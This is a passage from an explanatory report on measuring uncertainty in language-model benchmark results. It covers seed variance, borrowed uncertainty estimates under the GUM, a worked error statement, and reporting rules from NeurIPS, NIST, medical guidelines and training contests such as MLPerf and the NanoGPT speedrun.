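Researchers also need to check what their seed changes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), scores from three fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The researchers then found that the seed had not been passed to the data shuffler, so all three runs had seen the examples in the same order. They kept the figures but called them a lower bound. The understatement may be small, since the initial weights alone produced most of the variation between pre-training runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Fine-tuning may behave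 differently, however.

Repeating only post-training misses the variation from the pre-training seed, which can be larger than the variation from the post-training seed. Based on the variance shares in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, a developer that repeated only the safety training would have measured about 60 percent of the full standard deviation between seeds.

### Borrowing a value from earlier models

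If a developer has no repeats of the current recipe, it can use the spread it measured for earlier recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, used the 7.7-point range from their three Qwen runs to judge results from other model families. They called this "an assumption carried across, not a measurement" and thought the only transferable lesson was that differences between single runs are unreliable. They also recommended making an extra run before comparing recipes.

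A standard deviation borrowed from another training recipe can be wrong even if the recipes differ only slightly. *What Broke & Why* reports that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format instead of the usual 16-bit one cut the standard deviation between runs to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed to support the same claim from 56 to about 7.

A hierarchical model, like those used earlier for small tests, can take such differences into account. Suppose a developer has trained small versions of six earlier recipes five times each and tested them on so many questions that nearly all the spread between runs is seed effect. The standard deviations are 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 1.20 and 1.75 points. Five runs give an imprecise standard deviation, so some of the differences between these values are due to chance. The model estimates that chance accounts for about two thirds of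 the variance in their logarithms and real differences between recipes account for the rest. The estimated true standard deviation is about 1.0 point for a typical recipe and roughly between 0.5 and 2.0 points for the next one. This range assumes that the next recipe resembles the earlier ones and that the spread does not change with model size.

Measurement scientists have an established way to report such borrowed values. JCGM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) classifies uncertainties by how people obtain them. Type A uncertainties come from statistical analysis of repeated observations, while Type B uncertainties come from other information, such as earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specifications, a calibration certificate or expert judgement. A laboratory that weighs a sample ten times can calculate the scatter itself (Type A), but it has to take the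 possible error of its reference weight from the calibration certificate (Type B).

The GUM expresses both types as standard deviations and combines them in the same way. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Sometimes the only available information is a limit. If a developer believed that no seed could shift a score by more than 3 points, and considered every shift within that limit equally likely, the GUM would give a standard uncertainty of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points.

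A borrowed value for seed variance can make a guess look like a measurement, which is a good reason to label it and show how the result changes with other values. Leaving it out of an interval for the training procedure would be worse, because that amounts to setting the seed variance to zero.

A developer with no estimate of seed variation to borrow can instead report the largest seed variation at which its claim would still hold, so that readers can judge whether the true variation is plausibly smaller. Suppose a new recipe beats the old one by 4 points, with one run of each, and the standard error of that difference from questions and answers is 1.0 point. The 95% interval for the difference between the two recipes stays above zero as long as the standard deviation across seeds is below 1.26 points for each recipe.

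### A worked error statement

Suppose a frontier model, trained once, scores 72.0 percent on 1,000 independent tasks, answering each one five times. Its average scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 38 points, so the standard error of the overall score is 38/√1,000, or 1.2 points. This measured part of the uncertainty covers the choice of tasks, the randomness of the answers, and the interaction between this training run and these tasks. The 95% interval for the released model on similar tasks is plus or minus 2.4 points.

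For a claim about the training procedure, the developer adds the seed effect, using the value of 1.0 point from its six earlier recipes. The combined standard error is √(1.2² + 1.0²), or 1.56 points. The 1.0-point value is uncertain by about 35 percent, since a factor of two corresponds to roughly two standard deviations. The GUM treats a value this uncertain as if it came from about five runs. This raises the multiplier for the combined interval from 1.96 to 2.07, giving an interval of plus or minus 3.2 points.

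The developer could report the result like this:

> The released model scored 72.0 percent on 1,000 tasks, with five answers per task. We measured a 95% interval of ± 2.4 points for this model on new tasks of the same kind. For models that the same procedure would produce, we estimate an interval of ± 3.2 points, assuming a standard deviation of 1.0 point between training runs. We took that standard deviation from small versions of six earlier recipes and have not measured it for this one. If the true value is 0.5 points, the interval is ± 2.5 points, and if it is 2.0 points, the interval is ± 4.6 points. Neither the measured nor the estimated interval covers other prompts, tools or hardware. We trained one model and did not choose it from several candidates. We do not know how often this procedure fails to produce a particular skill.

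The last sentence is necessary because the calculation assumes that scores from different seeds follow a bell curve. That assumption fails if some runs learn a skill and others don't. The statement also gives the measured and borrowed parts separately, so a reader with better evidence about seed variance can replace the 1.0 and recalculate the interval.

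## What standards require and what developers report

The error statement at the end of the previous section gives the number of trained models, what each interval means and where the value for seed variance came from. Guidelines for animal and medical research recommend reporting the equivalent facts, and many journals expect authors to follow them.

ARRIVE 2.0 (2020) covers experiments on animals. It requires researchers to name the experimental unit, which can be a single animal, a litter or a cage, and to report the exact number of units in each group and a measure of variability for each group's results. If a researcher gives a drug to pregnant rats and studies the pups, the unit is the litter, because pups with the same mother all received the drug through her. If a laboratory applied these rules to a comparison of two training methods, with one training run of each, it would have to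 report "n = 1 per group", however many questions the models had answered.

Under CONSORT 2025, reports of randomized clinical trials should give the estimated effect of the treatment and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. The effect is a difference between groups, so the interval must be for that difference. AI developers usually give each model its own error bar instead, so readers have to guess how uncertain the difference between models is.

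SAMPL (2013), a guide to reporting statistics in biomedical articles, warns against using a standard error to describe how much data vary. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so it can make widely scattered results look consistent. The guide also favors putting the standard deviation in brackets after the mean rather than after a ± sign, which could stand for several things.

### The NeurIPS checklist

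NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) describes how the checklist's question about error bars has changed. The organizers first asked whether authors had reported error bars and gave one example, error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". In 2023 they added other information about statistical significance as an alternative, and in 2024 they added detailed instructions for calculating and labeling error bars.

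The error-bar item in NeurIPS (2026) no longer includes the word "seed". Authors now answer whether their error bars are "suitably and correctly defined" and should state the "factors of variability" the bars capture. Its examples include the split between training and test data, initialization and the overall run. Authors should also explain their method and assumptions and say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

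A researcher who trains one model and calculates an interval from the test questions can therefore answer yes, as long as the paper explains what the interval covers. The 2021 wording did not strictly rule this out, since repeated seeds were only an example, but the example directed authors to think about training. The current item does more to prevent unlabelled error bars, but it is less likely to prompt anyone to ask how many models the researcher trained.

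Some other items also apply to repeated training. Under limitations, authors should consider whether they tested their approach with only a few runs. Under computing resources, they should report the amount used for each run and disclose whether the whole project used more, for example on failed experiments omitted from the paper. Readers can then learn that runs were discarded, but not what those runs scored.

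The reproducibility item says that authors who contribute a new algorithm should explain how to reproduce it. Authors who contribute a new model, such as a large language model, can provide either a way to reproduce the model or access to it. Access is enough to check a claim about the trained model, but not a claim about the training procedure.

NeurIPS requires authors to disclose whether they report error bars, but it does not require them to report any. It rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. Authors may answer no to the question about error bars and explain that the extra runs would have taken too much compute. NeurIPS tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that such an answer is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should generally be rewarded for being open about limitations.

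The *Reproducibility Checklist* from the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers results that involve several experiments, such as a hyperparameter search. For these, it lists "the exact number of training and evaluation runs" among the things to report, along with the criterion for choosing among the candidates and summary statistics such as the mean and variance. With the number of runs and the selection rule, a reader can judge how much of the chosen candidate's score might be luck.

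### Guidance for evaluators and regulators

REFORMS (2024) is a checklist of 32 questions for researchers who use machine learning to make scientific claims, for example to predict disease or civil war. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines developed it, and following it is voluntary. Under one item, researchers report uncertainty estimates, such as confidence intervals or standard deviations, and explain how they calculated them. The item does not specify which sources of variation the estimates should include, so an interval that reflects only variation in the test data would satisfy it.

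NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance specifically for language-model benchmarks. It announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The guidance is meant mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and it covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

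Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that NIST named two additive sources of variation in the draft, the random sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. The first corresponds to E in the repeated-measures model, and the second to B and C together. Neither includes A, the effect of the training seed. NIST also warned that prompt formats and test environments can cause variation that the statistical analysis does not account for.

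Most of the draft's intended readers want to know about one finished model, so leaving out A is reasonable for them. The omission matters only if a developer cites such a test as evidence that its training method works.

The Princeton University researchers want the draft to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. The draft discusses the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different tasks in each run. A company can keep a model away from the tasks it fails only if they are the same ones each time.

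Only repeated attempts at the same question show whether a model is consistent, so questions are worth repeating even when new ones would give a more precise score. The Princeton researchers therefore ask evaluators to publish the variance between runs for each task as well as the average.

Government institutes have since published joint guidance for independent evaluators who use existing tests. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance on best practice. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it still cited as a draft in July 2026.

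The network advises evaluators to run several trials per question, use power analysis to choose the number of questions where possible, and keep full logs along with the model version, hosting company and settings. Its only advice on uncertainty, one sentence in a list of common problems, is to report "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but it does not specify which sources of variation these should cover. These options are also not interchangeable in a chart, since a bar of one standard error on each side is about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

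Another part of the guidance can make results less precise. The network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark for tuning prompts and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune on the questions they report. If a model scores 80 percent on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 5.6 points. With only 40 to 59 questions, it widens to plus or minus 10 to 12 points. The network adds that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a short benchmark, an evaluator might do better to tune on a different set of similar questions.

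The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight than any of these documents. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and faulty questions or too small a sample could undermine it. External validity means that the test's results also hold in real-world conditions.

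All three requirements apply to evaluations of a model, and reproducibility here means that another evaluator could repeat the test. A developer can meet the reproducibility requirement without retraining the model. This is enough for judging a released model, but not for accepting a training method as safe for future models.

### Contests that require repeated training

Two well-known competitions require participants to train a model more than once. Both evaluate the training process, so a single trained model would be weak evidence.

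MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly a computer system can train a given model to a fixed level of quality. Because the time depends partly on the seed, most of its tests require participants to submit five or ten runs. MLPerf discards the fastest and the slowest and averages the rest. Seeds must come from a clock or another source of randomness, so that participants can't pick ones they already know reach the target quickly.

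Mattson and colleagues explained these numbers in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2020). For image tasks, five runs were enough for 90 percent of results from the same system to fall within 5 percent of one another. Other tasks varied more, and even with ten runs, 90 percent of results fell within 10 percent of one another. The organizers thus measured the variation and decided how much they could accept before choosing the number of runs.

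For a test based on the language model GPT-3, MLPerf reduced the number of runs to three, so discarding the fastest and slowest leaves only the middle one. Participants also start from a saved checkpoint and complete only a small part of the full training, so the three runs share all the randomness of the earlier training, like the late branches in the previous section. The runs are suitable for comparing the speed of computers, but they would be of little use for estimating how much fully trained models differ.

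The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jordan, who also measured the variation between CIFAR-10 networks, started it in 2024. Because the loss varies between runs, competitors who change the training method must submit enough runs to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28, with p < 0.01. Changes that only make the software faster, without affecting learning, are exempt.

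A one-sided t-test illustrates the rule. It divides the difference between the average loss and 3.28 by the standard error of the average. Suppose a competitor's runs have a standard deviation of 0.0015.

| Runs submitted | Standard error of the average | Highest average loss that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | None |
| 3 | 0.00087 | 3.2740 |
| 10 | 0.00047 | 3.2787 |

With three runs, the average loss has to be 0.0060 below the target, but with ten it has to be only 0.0013 below. This rewards repetition, because reaching a lower loss takes longer, so a competitor who does more runs can stop training earlier and post a faster time. The rule does not remove the effect of selection, however. If competitors tried 100 methods whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, about one would pass by luck.

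These competitors can afford to repeat their runs because each run is short. By late 2025 the record was under three minutes, which uses at most 0.4 chip-hours. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, ten runs cost about $8. Ten pre-training runs of a frontier model, at 10²⁶ operations each, would cost more than $1 billion. MLPerf's participants spend much more than these competitors, but many of them sell chips or computing time and use the results in their advertising.

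Both contests also have a single outcome that a program can measure with little noise. A frontier developer cares about hundreds of abilities and behaviours, and some of them may vary between seeds far more than the loss does. Copying the speedrun's test would show whether a method reliably reaches a certain loss, but not whether every run learned to refuse dangerous requests.

### What published error bars show

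The error bars that developers report on benchmark scores usually show one standard error, according to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026). The paper gives examples from developers and evaluation groups.

| Organization | Published error bars |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One standard error, for a mathematics system made of several agents |
| Epoch AI | One standard error, with a label in only two views of its interactive chart |
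| Scale AI | A ± figure that the full leaderboard calls a "range" |
| Anthropic | Bars from "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no stated confidence level |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, with a label |

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was the only organization Arawjo found that used 95% intervals. Arawjo's examples show that readers cannot compare error bars from different organizations without checking what each one means. The examples are a convenience sample from one researcher's reading, so they don't show how common each practice is.

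An error bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time if the estimate is normally distributed. Arawjo argues that readers treat such bars as near-certain limits and see a clear winner whenever two bars do not overlap. When two models have equally long error bars that just touch, the right conclusion depends on what the bars represent.

| What each bar shows | p-value if the scores are independent | p-value if question scores have a correlation of 0.5 |
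|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

The same error bars can therefore mean almost anything from weak to very strong evidence. Longer bars only partly solve this problem, because the strength of the evidence also depends on whether the questions are paired. Readers comparing two models need the interval for the difference between their scores, which CONSORT requires for clinical trials and Miller recommends for benchmarks.

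Arawjo also objects to the way charts present intervals. Studies found that chart readers consider values inside a bar more likely than values just above it, and treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary. Arawjo proposes drawing the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. This could help readers understand the measured uncertainty, but it cannot show variation that the calculation left out, such as variation across training seeds.

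Anthropic's label leaves unclear which sources of variation the error bars include, and this matters more than the confidence level. If the company redrew the answers but kept the questions fixed, the bars include only variation between answers, so they are correct for the model's score on those questions but too narrow for similar ones. In the worked example with 500 questions and four answers each, the standard error was 0.63 points for the fixed questions and 1.84 for new ones. Doubling the first figure would give a 95% margin of error for the fixed questions, but that margin would still be much too small for new ones.

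Many researchers report no uncertainty for their results. *Measuring what Matters*, the review cited earlier for how benchmark builders choose their questions, found that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark papers used statistical tests, a figure Arawjo quotes. Its 29 reviewers examined papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences that presented benchmarks for language models, and looked among other things at how the papers compared models.

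The 16 percent, about 71 papers, measures how people who build benchmarks analyse their own first results. It isn't a rate of compliance with the NeurIPS checklist, because the papers came from several conferences and years, and it doesn't cover developers' release announcements or papers that propose training methods. Benchmark papers usually test finished models, so even those 71 probably contained little about training seeds.

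### Objections to stricter rules

Several full training runs of a frontier model cost too much to require, and NeurIPS already accepts cost as a reason for not reporting error bars. Cost is a much weaker objection to the other requirements. Calculating a standard error across questions takes no extra answers and almost no computing time, and stating that a result comes from one training run adds no expense. The cost of repeated answers falls between these extremes. Five attempts per task cost five times as much as one, which can be expensive for long agent tests. An evaluator who can afford only one attempt per question can still publish a valid confidence interval for performance on new questions.

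A researcher who answers no because repeats were too expensive explains why the seed variance is unknown, but gives readers no idea how large it might be. An estimate borrowed from other work, which would count as Type B under the GUM, would at least let readers see how much the conclusion depends on that variance.

Companies may also want to keep information secret. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, and it accepts that access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users. Recht attributes the lack of a code requirement to the large share of papers from private companies. Recht also finds it absurd that authors must disclose the normal approximation behind an error bar but not the program that produced the result.

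The criticism of the priorities is fair, but most of the information needed for an error bar reveals little about how a company trains its models. The number of runs, the standard deviation between them and the rule for choosing the released model do not disclose the training data or architecture. A company can also publish the score for each question under a code number, which lets others calculate paired differences while the questions stay private. Full transcripts are more sensitive because the test questions in them can end up in future training data. The Princeton University researchers still support releasing them because transcripts of a customer-service test showed something the final scores did not, that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

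Recht also doubts that error bars are useful on very small tests. For a mathematics competition with 15 questions, Recht advises looking at the answers, and argues that it is interesting if a machine solves even one of the problems. That is right if the question is whether a model can solve such a problem at all, because one correct, checked solution proves that it can and an error bar would add nothing.

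Rankings and claims of improvement need an interval around the score, because reading a model's answers to 15 problems does not show how it would do on the next 15. People regularly use tests this small to argue that one training method is better than another. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published reasoning models, several reported gains on 30-problem tests were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers could have seen this if the scores had been reported with intervals. Reading the answers is still worthwhile, because a model that found the solutions online would also have a high score and a narrow interval.

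Recht also makes a broader, historical argument that the ideas that advanced machine learning most in the past 15 years, such as attention and the Adam training algorithm, came from researchers' intuition and not from careful significance tests. He is right about how the ideas arose, but thousands of other researchers then used them in their own training runs, with other seeds, data and models. The ideas that survived had been replicated far more often than any checklist would require. A new method that adds one point to a benchmark score does not yet have that support. Nobody else may try it for months, and a frontier company may never publish enough detail for anyone to try it.

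The last objection is that people fill in checklists without thinking. By Recht's count, the NeurIPS checklist has doubled in length to 3,800 words, and nobody has shown that its statistical instructions improve the conference's roughly 30,000 submissions. The best evidence from another field supports this doubt. Hair and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial at the journal PLOS ONE with nearly 1,700 manuscripts on animal research. Editorial staff asked half of the authors to submit a completed checklist for an earlier version of ARRIVE. None of the published papers in either group fully complied with it.

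That trial shows that asking authors for a completed form is not enough. The speedrun's rule does work, because competitors have to submit the logs of their runs and a short program calculates the p-value from them. A question that asks for a number is also harder to answer out of habit than a yes-or-no question. An author who writes "one training run" tells readers something useful, even if the author didn't think it important.

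In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues that a research community should have very few mandates and supports only one, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. For small experiments, such openness would often be better than an error bar, because anyone who doubted the result could retrain the model. For a frontier model, open weights would let outsiders measure how the score varies with the questions, the answers and the set-up. Even if the code and data were also open, hardly anyone could afford to measure the variation between training runs, so outsiders would still depend on what the developer disclosed about those runs.
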